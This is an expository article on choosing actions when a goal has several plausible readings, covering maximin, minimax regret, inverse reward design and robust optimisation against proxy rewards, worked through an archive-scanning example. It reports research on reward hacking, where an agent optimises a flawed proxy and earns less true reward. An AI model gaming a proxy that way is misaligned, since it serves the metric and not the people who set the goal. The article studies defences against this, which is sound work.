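# Minimax regret and robust satisficing when a goal has several plausible readings

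## One goal, several readings, and a table for choosing between actions

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, an organisation or a computer program) should choose between actions when it does not know everything that bears on the choice. In most of the theory, the agent's goal is fixed and only the facts are uncertain, such as whether it will rain or whether a drug will work. But goals can be uncertain too. Someone told to "preserve this archive" may know all there is to know about paper, ink and scanners, and still not know whether making a perfect digital copy of a letter and then pulping the original counts as preserving it.

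A *reading* is one possible interpretation of such a goal, precise enough to assign a value to every outcome. When several readings are plausible and there is no agreed way to tell which is right, a common approach is to weight each reading by its probability and maximise the average. Maximin, minimax regret and robust satisficing instead limit how badly the agent does if the reading it would have chosen turns out to be wrong.

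### How a goal comes to have several readings

Before copying became cheap, keeping the information in a document nearly always meant keeping the document itself. In 1979 the US National Archives and Records Service began to consider replacing paper records on a large scale with miniaturised copies, and it needed a way to decide which originals it could discard. Its committee's report, *Intrinsic Value in Archival Material* (1982), reserved the term "intrinsic value" for records whose original physical form is the only acceptable form for preservation. The committee applied this definition to real holdings and found that a foot of wartime correspondence about prisoners of war working on farms had no intrinsic value, so copies would do. Sixty feet of files on abandoned military reservations did have it, partly because of their age and partly because military historians use them. The Air Force's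 photographs and films of supposed UFOs also had it, since people who doubt a photograph may want to test the negative. The committee expected archivists to keep disagreeing about such cases, both among colleagues and across generations.

*The Last Appraisal* (Potter, 2026) explains that under current US rules, an agency may scan a permanent paper record, validate the scan and destroy the paper before the record reaches the National Archives. The scan then counts as the permanent record. Exceptions include records with intrinsic value and records from before 1950.

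The instruction to keep the records stayed the same, but the range of things an archivist could do with them changed. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has a general account of how this happens. Most everyday concepts are bundles of features that usually occur together. When an agent's picture of the world changes and the features no longer occur together, it becomes unclear what the concept applies to. Armstrong calls this model splintering, or reward splintering when the goal itself depended on that concept.

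In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives the example of an AI that earns reward for certain pictures of people. In its training pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has "sad". While the two features go together, it makes no difference whether the reward is for the smile or for the word. Once the AI learns to change the writing, it can produce a glum face marked "happy", and two possible ways of extending its old reward disagree about that picture. Armstrong would have the AI generate both extensions as candidates once it notices the split.

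A change of view doesn't always splinter a concept. A car in a new colour is still a car, and Armstrong thinks inertial mass has only one real successor in relativity. But temperature has at least two successors: the quantity physicists define from energy and entropy, and the warmth people feel.

A goal can also have several readings without anyone's concepts changing, because the available evidence about the goal fits more than one. Researchers mostly study this with *reward functions*. A reward function represents a reading formally by giving each state or action a number, and these numbers are added up over time. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that learns to search mazes in which the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" reward almost the same behaviour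 in those mazes, but they reward different behaviour when the cheese is somewhere else. In this case the designers know which goal they meant, and training in a few unusual mazes would distinguish the two.

Other ambiguities are more stubborn. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to work out someone's reward function from their behaviour, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out how much it leaves open even when the observer knows how the person plans. Let r(s, a) be the true reward for taking action a in state s, let β be the factor that discounts each later step, and let p(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the action leads to state s′. Now pick any function h that attaches a number to each state, and define a new reward:

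rₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

Each step adds a bonus for the state where it arrives, and the next step subtracts the same bonus. Over a long run everything cancels except −h of the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does. So r and rₕ rank all courses of action alike, and behaviour cannot show which reward is the person's own. This is harmless as long as nothing else changes, because both rewards favour the same actions. But the cancellation depends on the probabilities p. If the finished list of rewards rₕ is used in an environment where actions have different effects, the bonuses generally no longer cancel. Then r and rₕ may favour different actions, even though no observation in the old environment could tell them apart.

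The ambiguity gets much worse if the observer does not know how well the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward into action. They show that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and simply produce the observed behaviour. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, since reversing the sign of the reward and adjusting the planner to match gives the same behaviour at about the same complexity. An archivist who never sends a box to the scanner may prize the originals and act sensibly on that, or she may want everything scanned and be very bad at getting it done. Most people would reject the second explanation, and they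 would probably be right, but they would be relying on an assumption about how her behaviour relates to her aims that cannot be inferred from the behaviour alone.

Collecting people's choices between pairs of options does not solve this problem either. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), we cannot use such choices to distinguish what people value from what they happened to pay attention to and what they pick by default. More data of the same kind does not help, but different kinds of evidence may. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions observing people in additional environments and imposing extra restrictions on the reward, though it still treats the learned reward as only partly determined.

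### Uncertainty about the goal and uncertainty about the facts

The economist Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* lists the parts that models of choice generally need, including a set of alternatives, the outcomes that each alternative might lead to, and a pay-off function that puts a value on each outcome. Ordinary uncertainty is about which outcome an alternative will lead to, whereas uncertainty about how to read a goal is about which pay-off function to use.

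The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a standard example of ordinary uncertainty about facts. A doctor, Jill, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, drug A has a value of 90 and drugs B and C each average 0, so she should prescribe A. Jill knows what she wants for her patient and is uncertain only about which drug would cure him, which a laboratory could determine.

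The archive agent may be in the opposite position. It can know exactly what the scanner will do to the letter, but inspecting the pulp will not show whether the letter has survived in the sense that mattered. In practice, both kinds of uncertainty usually occur together, since scanners jam and basements flood. The convenient way to handle both is to fix one reading, average over the possible physical outcomes, and call the result the action's value under that reading. Doing this for each reading leaves only the disagreement between readings.

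Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, hold that uncertainty about basic moral principles has no bearing on what a person ought to do. She ought to follow the true principles, whatever she believes. Their arguments are about morality and do not obviously carry over to an agent with someone else's ambiguous instruction. Even if they do, they give the agent little guidance, because it doesn't know which reading is true.

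### The archive table

Suppose an agent has to preserve an archive of decaying papers and has three *options*, the actions open to it. It can scan destructively, which means cutting the bindings, running the loose sheets through a fast machine and throwing them away. It can scan carefully, by hand, and put each sheet back in its box. Or it can leave the papers alone. The goal has two readings. Under "Contents", the archive survives to the extent that people can still read the text of the documents. Under "Originals", it survives to the extent that the physical papers do.

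| Option | Value under Contents | Value under Originals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scan destructively | 100 | 0 |
| Scan carefully | 70 | 30 |
| Leave the papers alone | 35 | 40 |

The numbers are invented, but they have a plausible explanation. Under Contents, fast scanning captures every page. Careful scanning is worth 70 because it is slow and some pages fade before they are scanned. Leaving the papers untouched is worth 35 because they become less legible each year. Under Originals, fast scanning leaves nothing because it destroys the papers. Leaving the boxes shut is worth only 40 because paper rots, and careful scanning is worth slightly less because handling does some damage.

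Each entry in the table is one option's *value under a reading*. The two readings form the *candidate set*, the list of readings that a decision rule takes into account. The list has two members because someone judged that two features of an archive matter. Armstrong makes the same point about the smiling faces, where the data contain many features that might separate and people pick out the two that seem important to them. An option can also be a *policy*, a complete plan for what the agent does in each situation, and the definitions stay the same.

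The two columns rank the options in opposite orders. Careful scanning is second in both, so an agent certain of either reading would never choose it. The decision rules differ largely in whether an agent unsure of the reading should ever choose it.

### Averaging over the readings

A *credence* is the probability an agent gives to a reading being the right one. Under the *expected value rule*, the agent chooses the option with the highest average value across readings, weighted by credence. Philosophers who apply the same idea to rival moral theories call it maximising expected choiceworthiness.

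Let the agent's credence be 70% in Contents and 30% in Originals:

- Scan destructively: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70
- Scan carefully: 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58
- Leave the papers alone: 0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 40 = 36.5

So it scans destructively. Adding the scores assumes that a point under Contents is worth the same as a point under Originals, which is contested.

At 70% the agent would have done the same by acting on its favourite reading alone, but if the credence in Contents is 45%, the two methods give different results. The favourite reading is then Originals, and an agent acting on that alone leaves the papers in their boxes. The averages are 45 for destructive scanning, 48 for careful scanning and 37.75 for leaving the papers alone, so an agent following the expected value rule scans carefully, although that is best under neither reading. The main argument for the rule is that it takes account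 of how much is at stake under each reading as well as how likely each is. Destructive scanning has the highest average when the credence in Contents is above 50%, careful scanning when it is between about 22% and 50%, and leaving the papers alone when it is lower.

Someone might refuse the answer at 70% for either of two reasons, and they are worth keeping apart.

One problem is that the 70% may have no foundation. Evidence changes a credence only if it is more probable under one reading than under the other. If the instructions and the archivist's past behaviour fit Contents and Originals equally well, then studying them will leave an agent that starts at 70% and an agent that starts at 40% where they were. The first will destroy the papers and the second will scan them carefully, only because they started with different credences. A more candid agent might commit itself only to a range,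 say from 40% to 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this way of representing uncertainty, which uses a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Each option then has a range of expected values, from 40 to 80 for destructive scanning and from 46 to 62 for careful scanning. These ranges overlap, and philosophers disagree about what the agent should do next. Some would permit any option that comes out ahead on at least one probability in the set, while others think it is indeterminate what the agent ought to do. A defender of the expected value rule can answer that a rough 70% is still information, and that its roughness is no reason to discard it. That answer seems right if the number reflects some evidence, but much weaker if it reflects none.

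The other reason is that a person may accept the 70% and still find the zero under Originals unacceptable. Compared with careful scanning, destructive scanning gains 30 points if Contents is right and loses 30 if Originals is right. At 70 to 30 the trade has a positive average, but the objector still declines it. The natural reply is that if losing the papers is that bad, the table is wrong and the entry should be lower than 0. Anything below −40 would put careful scanning ahead. An agent can also keep the rule but build in caution by averaging a utility that falls steeply as outcomes get worse, instead of raw value. Many objectors would probably be content with one of these repairs. Others think the entries are correct and still will not let a likely gain under one reading offset a disaster under another. They are rejecting the averaging itself, so they need a different rule.

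### Three rules that do without credences

*Maximin* means choosing the option with the highest value under its worst reading. *Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest regret under any reading is smallest. An option's regret under a reading is the value of the best available option under that reading minus the value of the option chosen. *Robust satisficing* means choosing an option that is good enough under as wide a range of readings as possible.

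The ideas behind them come from the theory of decisions without probabilities, which developed in statistics and economics in the middle of the twentieth century. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces its beginnings to the statistician Abraham Wald. From 1939 Wald treated statistics as choosing actions while the true state of the world is unknown. He did not want the solution to depend on prior probabilities for those states, and he thought it reasonable to minimise the largest expected loss. Maximin is the same idea with values in place of losses. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, used the theory of two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss to prove that such solutions exist under quite weak conditions.

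For minimax regret, Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite Savage's 1951 paper, *The Theory of Statistical Decision*. Leonard Savage is a surprising source, because his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics also made expected utility the economists' standard of rational choice. Satisficing goes back to Simon, who doubted that people facing complicated choices calculate averages or maxima at all. He proposed that they look for a satisfactory pay-off. He extended this idea to a person with several values that can't be measured on a common scale, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. An option is satisfactory if it reaches an acceptable level on each.

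Wald's unknown was a state of the world. Replacing states with readings leaves the arithmetic unchanged but removes two advantages. A statistician can usually make another observation to learn more about the state, and can often measure the losses under every state in money. An agent choosing between Contents and Originals may have no test to tell them apart and no common unit for measuring losses under both.

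## Maximin: choosing by the worst reading

A maximin agent takes the option with the highest value under its worst reading. If Vᵢ(π) is the value of policy π under reading i, the agent looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of (min over i of Vᵢ(π))

In the archive table, destructive scanning does worst under Originals, where it is worth 0. Careful scanning also does worst under Originals, at 30. Leaving the papers alone does worst under Contents, at 35, so a maximin agent leaves them alone. The choice would be the same if destructive scanning earned a million under Contents instead of 100. Maximin still needs the two columns to share a scale, because it compares 35 points under Contents with 30 under Originals.

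### A game against an opponent who picks the reading

Maximin is easiest to analyse as a two-person game of the kind Wald used. The agent announces its policy, and an opponent then picks the reading that makes the result worst. The opponent is imaginary, but a policy that does well against it will do at least as well whichever reading is right.

The agent can also improve on 35 by choosing at random. Suppose it scans carefully with probability p and otherwise leaves the papers alone. Its average value is 35 + 35p under Contents and 40 − 10p under Originals. Both are about 38.9 when p is 1/9. The mixture works because the two options do badly under different readings, so the opponent cannot exploit both weaknesses with one choice. The opponent must choose before the random draw. If it could wait for the result, it would hold the agent to 30 or 35, depending on the draw.

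No other mixture guarantees more. To see this, suppose the opponent moves first and picks Contents with probability 2/9 and Originals with probability 7/9. Careful scanning and leaving the papers alone then both average 38.9 and destructive scanning averages 22.2, so no mixture of the three can average more than 38.9. These probabilities are the *least favourable weights*, the weights on the readings that make the agent's best achievable average lowest. A maximin agent that can randomise therefore acts as if its credence in Contents were 2/9, or about 22%, the credence at which the expected value rule switches between careful scanning and leaving the papers alone. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, prove that for policies over many steps the order of play makes no difference as long as the set of reward functions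 is convex, meaning that it contains every blend of its members.

It's less clear that anyone would want to run an archive this way. The 38.9 is an average, and any single collection is still either scanned or not. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which may be hard to explain to the practitioners who would use the policy. An archivist with many similar boxes can do better by carefully scanning one box in nine and leaving the other eight. If values add up across boxes, she gets an average of 38.9 per box under either reading without randomising.

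### Computing maximin for a policy

Suppose a policy runs over many steps and each reading is a reward function. Let μ(s, a) be how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value under a reward function r is the sum of μ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions. This value is linear in μ, so for a finite list of reward functions Grand-Clément writes maximin as a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The program maximizes a number t, subject to two constraints: t can be no higher than the policy's value under any reward function on the list, and μ must be a set of frequencies that some policy could produce.

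For the archive, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities of scanning destructively, scanning carefully and leaving the papers alone. The program is to maximise t subject to

- t ≤ 100x₁ + 70x₂ + 35x₃ (Contents)
- t ≤ 30x₂ + 40x₃ (Originals)
- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1, with none of them negative

and its solution is the mixture above. Each additional reading adds one line. Uncertainty about what actions will do is much harder to handle, because value is not linear in the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Gadot and colleagues note that the general version of that problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case.

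The guarantee also depends on whether the agent sees its reward as it goes. In an example from Grand-Clément, one candidate reward function gives 1 for action A and 0 for action B, and the other does the reverse. An agent that never sees its reward can do no better than toss a coin at each step. If each step counts for 0.9 of the one before, this guarantees an expected total of 5. An agent that sees its first reward knows which action to repeat from then on, and averages 9.5. But if the candidate set also contains the blend that gives ½ for either action, the worst case is that blend, where watching the rewards doesn't help, and the guarantee falls back to 5. An agent with an ambiguous goal usually can't see its reward either. It can count the pages it has scanned, but it can't see how much reward they earn under the correct reading.

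### One worst reading for the whole plan, or a new one at every step

Suppose the archive fills nine rooms, the table applies to each room, and a plan's value is the sum of its rooms' values. Scanning one room carefully and leaving the other eight alone is worth 70 + 8 × 35 = 350 under Contents and 30 + 8 × 40 = 350 under Originals. Leaving all nine rooms alone is worth 315 under Contents and 360 under Originals. If the same reading applies to every room, scanning one room is worth at least 350 and leaving all nine alone is worth at least 315, so maximin selects scanning one room.

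If the opponent can choose a new reading for each room after seeing what the agent did there, it judges the scanned room by Originals and the other eight by Contents. The plan that scans one room is then worth only 30 + 8 × 35 = 310. Leaving every room alone is still worth 315, so maximin now selects that. Scanning one room was a hedge because it earned most under the reading that was worst for the rest of the plan. An opponent that can change readings between rooms removes the benefit of such hedges. This version never gives a plan a higher worst-case value, because the opponent can still use the same reading in every room. It's also an odd account of an ambiguous goal, since nobody thinks "preserve" might mean keeping the originals in room four and the contents everywhere else.

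The reason to use it anyway is that it simplifies computation. The standard way to solve a planning problem is one state at a time, which is simple if the worst reward in one state does not depend on the worst reward in another. Researchers call a set of rewards with this property *rectangular*. Gadot and colleagues prove that running the standard method on a set without this property instead solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains it. With two readings and nine rooms, that larger set has 2⁹ = 512 members, and 510 of them are combinations that nobody proposed.

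Gadot and colleagues also measured the loss this causes. Their candidate set contains every reward function within a total distance α of a given one, so the opponent has a single budget for all states. It does most damage by lowering the rewards that the policy collects most often, so a policy that spreads its visits more evenly has a better guarantee. They tested each policy on 1,000 reward functions whose errors were correlated across states and averaged its results on the worst 5%. Policies trained against a single overall budget did better than policies trained against a separate budget in every state, and their results depended less on choosing the right α. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, found a similar pattern when the uncertainty was about the effects of actions. The same policy had a higher worst-case value when the uncertain effects were linked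 across states than when the opponent could choose them separately in each state.

### Inverse Reward Design

The archive agent starts with a list of readings. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to generate such a list from a *proxy reward*, the reward function a designer gave the agent, which may differ from what she intended. A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind and checks that it produces good behaviour in them. The method treats the proxy as evidence of what she wants in those situations, and as very weak evidence about anything else.

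In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her training maps contain dirt, grass and targets, but no lava. A reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the proxy she wrote does not show whether she minds the robot driving through lava.

To make this precise, they give each route a reward wᵀφ, where φ counts features of the route, such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses, and w is a list of weights on those features. Let w* be the weights Alice really has in mind and w̃ the weights in her proxy. They assume that

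P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*ᵀφ̃)

where φ̃ is the average feature count of the behaviour that the proxy produces on the training maps, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. In other words, she is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour that she really would value. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability distribution over w*. The hard part is scaling the probabilities so that they add to 1, since this means working out what the robot would have done under every other proxy she might have written. They approximate it either by sampling some of those proxies or by a short cut from inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot pretends to have seen β demonstrations of the behaviour φ̃.

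Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of weights from the distribution and use maximin on the sample. They observe that maximising expected reward would be equivalent to planning with the average reward function, which throws away the uncertainty they have just calculated. Probabilities affect which readings enter the sample, but after that an unlikely reading can decide the robot's route as easily as a likely one.

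Using maximin directly on the sample can give poor results, because the rule is sensitive to where zero falls on each reading's scale. The archive table has the same problem. If we add 10 to every value under Originals, the differences between options under that reading stay the same, and the expected value rule makes the same choices. But the worst values become 10, 40 and 35, and maximin switches to careful scanning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that each sampled reward function needs a reference point, and compared three. The one that worked best in their tests gave the average behaviour on the training maps a value of zero under every sampled reward function. They thought it worked best because the test maps resembled the training maps, and expected the right reference point to vary from case to case.

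They tested the method in a grid they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had lava on 5% of their squares. They measured how often the robot drove onto it in four versions of the task:

- The robot has a feature that identifies lava, but the training maps gave Alice no reason to set its weight with care.
- Two sensors agree on all the training maps, but on the test maps lava looks like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other.
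- The robot sees only 50 raw numbers for each square, and the proxy is a linear function fitted to examples of dirt, grass and targets.
- A classifier that knows only dirt, grass and targets labels each square, and the proxy rewards the labels.

When lava had its own feature, the robot using inverse reward design avoided the lava that the proxy would have sent it through. With the two sensors, it entered the deceptive squares less often than a robot that took the proxy literally, and it preferred targets on which both sensors agreed. The results with raw numbers were much the same, although nothing in the robot's data identified lava as a category. Every method did much worse with the classifier, which labelled some lava squares "target", so the inference had to work with mislabelled terrain.

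Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared using a single worst reward function for the whole route with choosing a new one at each step. The step-by-step version is more cautious and was substantially more reliable. This seems to conflict with the results of Gadot and colleagues, but the reason is probably that the sample was small and the extra caution made up for readings it had missed. Finding the worst case for a whole route requires one sampled reward function that gives suitably low rewards to every type of terrain. Choosing at each step can use one function that gives a low reward to lava and another that gives a low reward to grass.

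These results come from small grids with linear rewards. The method also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that it would steer around an unexpected pot of gold just as it steers around lava.

### A candidate set defined by correlation

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) describe an infinite candidate set by a formula and solve for its worst member exactly, without sampling. They start with a proxy reward and a *reference policy*, a known and acceptable way of behaving. Their main assumption, taken from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025), is that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, over the steps that the reference policy takes. A *step* is one action in one state. Laidlaw and colleagues say that *reward hacking* occurs when an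 agent optimises such a proxy and gets less true reward than the reference policy does.

Liu and colleagues rescale the proxy to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reference policy's steps. A reward function R belongs to the candidate set if, over the same steps, it has a fixed average M, a fixed standard deviation V and a correlation of r with the proxy. M and V shift and stretch every policy's worst case in the same way, so they don't affect which policy is best, and we can set them to 0 and 1. The opponent must choose a single R for the whole policy, and the conditions apply to all of the reference policy's steps together, so it can't make every step as bad as possible at once.

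To find the worst R for a policy π, let L(s, a) be how often π takes action a in state s, divided by how often the reference policy does. The value of π under R is then the average of L × R over the reference policy's steps. Now picture R as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The average and the correlation fix how far the arrow points along two directions, the constant one and the proxy. The standard deviation fixes its total length. By Pythagoras, this leaves a part of length √(1 − r²), which the opponent can point in any remaining direction. It does the most harm by pointing this part directly away from L. If we write e for the average proxy reward that π earns, the worst reward is

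R*(s, a) = r R_proxy(s, a) − √(1 − r²) × [L(s, a) − 1 − e R_proxy(s, a)] / √(χ² − e²)

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average of (L − 1)² over the reference policy's steps and measures how far the behaviour of π departs from the reference policy. So the worst reward function gives partial credit for the proxy, and then takes most away from actions that π has made much more common for no reason to do with the proxy. The value of π under R* is

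r e − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − e²)

and this is what the agent maximises. It is equation 9 in the paper, with M and V set to 0 and 1.

The term r e is the policy's proxy score, reduced because the proxy is only partly reliable. The factor √(1 − r²) measures how much freedom the correlation leaves the opponent, and it is 0 when r is 1 and 0.95 when r is 0.3. The last factor is the size of the departure from the reference policy, excluding the part that does more of what the proxy rewards. The opponent can't punish that part because the correlation fixes its value.

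For example, suppose r is 0.6, so √(1 − r²) is 0.8, and a policy's proxy score is one standard deviation above the reference policy's average. If the policy's χ² is 1.25, its worst case is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If it earned the same proxy score through more unusual behaviour, with a χ² of 2, its worst case would be 0.6 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. The reference policy has e = 0 and χ² = 0, so its worst case is 0. Liu and colleagues prove that if the true reward is in the candidate set, a policy that takes only steps the reference policy also takes improves on the reference policy by at least the amount in the formula. The agent should therefore depart from the reference policy only when the guaranteed gain is positive.

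Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), the method Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, also subtracts a penalty based on χ² from the proxy score. In the same units, ORPO's penalty is √(1 − r²) times √χ², while the penalty in Liu and colleagues' maximin formula is equivalent to √(1 − r²)/r times √(χ² − e²). When r is 0.3, the multipliers √(1 − r²) and √(1 − r²)/r are 0.95 and 3.2. Maximin therefore puts a much heavier penalty than ORPO on departures that the proxy does not account for, but no penalty on the rest.

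### The linear variant

The candidate set contains many reward functions that no one would have in mind. To exclude them, Liu and colleagues developed a variant in which every reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. In a traffic task, the features might be speed, acceleration and the gap between vehicles. The conditions on average, standard deviation and correlation are unchanged, but the opponent now chooses only the weights. No single formula gives the worst weights, so a numerical solver finds them for the current policy, training improves the policy against them, and these two steps repeat.

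The weights also show which features leave a policy most exposed. In a pandemic simulation where the proxy left out political costs, Liu and colleagues added that feature back and calculated the worst weights for the ORPO policy. Political costs received a weight of 0.95, one of the two largest.

### Tests in five environments

Liu and colleagues used five environments in which earlier researchers had found or built flawed proxies.

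- Traffic: self-driving cars merge onto a highway. The proxy rewards speed where the true reward counts commuting time. The reference policy imitates a standard model of human drivers.
- Pandemic: the agent sets the level of lockdown. The proxy omits political costs. The reference policy imitates a mixture of realistic and hand-made lockdown plans.
- Glucose: the agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The proxy measures the expected cost to the patient, and the true reward measures health risk. The reference policy imitates a conventional controller.
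- Tomato: the agent waters plants on a grid. The proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler. The reference policy includes 10% random actions.
- Language model: a model with 1.4 billion parameters answers prompts. A small reward model with 70 million parameters supplies the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward. The reference policy is the language model before this training.

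They trained every policy on the proxy alone. For each environment, they tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return. They compared the results with ORPO and, for the language model, also with an ensemble that averages five proxy reward models. The table gives true returns in each environment's own units. The worst-case returns are in the standardised units of the formula and exclude steps that the reference policy never takes.

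| Environment | True return, reference policy | True return, ORPO | True return, maximin | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, maximin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (true returns in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
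| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Maximin has the better worst case in every row, by a large margin in Traffic and Pandemic and a small one in Tomato. It also earns more true reward than the reference policy everywhere, while ORPO earns less than the reference policy in Pandemic and so counts as reward hacking there. But ORPO earns more true reward than maximin in Traffic, Tomato and the language model, where guarding against reward functions that turned out not to be the true one reduced maximin's gain. The ensemble reached only 16.12 on the language model.

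In the worst-case columns, all five maximin policies score below the reference policy, whose worst case is 0 by construction. By the rule they were trained to follow, keeping the reference policy would have been better. In Traffic, Pandemic and Glucose, training started from the reference policy and made the worst case worse. The cause is probably error in estimating L. Except in the language model task, the agent has to estimate L with a second neural network, which is trained to distinguish the agent's steps from the reference policy's. An agent that underestimates how unusual its behaviour is will stray too far from the reference policy. When Liu and colleagues gave ORPO a more thoroughly trained version of this network, its worst case improved from −19,600 to −13,500 in Traffic and from −27.5 to −8.8 in Glucose. In Tomato it reached −1.09, which is better than maximin.

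Liu and colleagues tried the linear variant only in Traffic and Pandemic, where it did beat the reference policy by its own standard, the score under the worst weights on the proxy's features. It scored 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic, while ordinary maximin scored −0.06 and −1.11. It also earned more true reward than ordinary maximin in both environments (−675 and −9.90). The advantage depends on having the right features. When the opponent could use the features of the true reward, some of which the agent had never trained on, the linear variant's scores dropped to −0.12 and −0.17, while ordinary maximin's did not change.

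A worst case is an extreme test, so they also evaluated the policies on 1,000 randomly chosen sets of weights with a given correlation to the proxy. In Traffic and Pandemic, ordinary maximin had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, though the linear variant was better at a few values. So the protection extends beyond the single worst reward function.

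### Actions the reference policy never takes

The conditions on the candidate set concern only the steps that the reference policy takes. If it never takes some action in some state, the set contains reward functions that make that action arbitrarily bad there, so the worst case for any policy that tries it has no lower limit. In theory, maximin with this set therefore rules out such actions completely, however well they score on the proxy. If the reference policy for the archive is what careful archivists have always done, and they have never destroyed an original, the agent must not destroy one either.

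Actions that the reference policy takes very rarely are almost as bad. If a policy spends 1% of its time on a step that makes up one millionth of the reference policy's behaviour, that alone raises √χ² to about 10. Such a step is too rare to have much effect on the average or the standard deviation, so the opponent can attach an enormous penalty to it, which can produce worst cases in the millions.

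In practice, the prohibition is only as reliable as the agent's estimate of what the reference policy does. In Traffic, the ORPO policy spent about 0.04% of its time on steps estimated to be entirely new, and the maximin policies spent none. In Pandemic and Glucose, Liu and colleagues detected no such steps for any policy, but they suspect their network may have failed to recognise them.

In Tomato, where they could count steps directly, they assumed each new step is worth some minimum R_min and added this to the worst case. Maximin then scores −1.37 + 0.0000101 × R_min, and ORPO with the better-trained network scores −1.09 + 0.0000309 × R_min. Maximin scores higher only if R_min is below about −13,500, in units where ordinary rewards vary by about 1. Whether that is plausible depends on how bad an untried action could be, which the reference policy's record cannot show.

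The linear variant is less strict. If the reference policy covers enough different combinations of features, the conditions limit the weights, and the weights give a value to every action, including untried ones. An archivist who has never pulped a letter may still have shown roughly how much she values the paper relative to the text by how she handles fragile or illegible letters. But this assumes that the value of pulping is a weighted sum of the same features, which cannot be tested against her past behaviour.

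## Minimax regret: limiting the shortfall from the best available option

A minimax regret agent compares each option with the best one available under each reading of the goal. The option's shortfall is its regret under that reading, and the agent picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. A maximin agent instead judges an option by what it achieves under its worst reading.

In the archive table, the best option under Contents is destructive scanning, at 100, and the best under Originals is leaving the papers alone, at 40. Subtracting each entry from the best in its column gives the regrets.

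| Option | Regret under Contents | Regret under Originals | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan destructively | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Scan carefully | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Leave the papers alone | 65 | 0 | 65 |

So a minimax regret agent scans carefully, whereas a maximin agent leaves the papers alone. The maximin agent rejects careful scanning because it is worth only 30 under Originals, while leaving the papers alone is worth at least 35, its value under Contents. But no option is worth more than 40 under Originals, so careful scanning gives up only 10 points there. Leaving the papers alone gives up 65 points under Contents, where the best option is worth 100.

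The rule goes back to Savage's 1951 paper. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) prefers to call the shortfall "loss". He thought "regret" was charged with emotion and might suggest that people always find out how far their choice fell short, which the archive agent may well never do.

In one of his examples, a player guesses whether the odd coin among three is a penny or a dime. The player pays a tax of 10 if it is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime, whatever the guess. The tax and the bonus don't affect regret, because no guess could have changed them. Similarly, adding 10 to every value under Originals changes a maximin agent's choice but leaves all the regrets the same. The readings can therefore have different zero points under minimax regret, but they must share a unit, because the rule compares 30 points lost under Contents with 40 lost under Originals.

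### Hedging between options

Suppose the agent scans destructively with probability q and carefully otherwise. Its average regret is 30 − 30q under Contents and 10 + 30q under Originals. Both are 20 when q is 1/3, so this mixture cuts the largest regret from 30 to 20.

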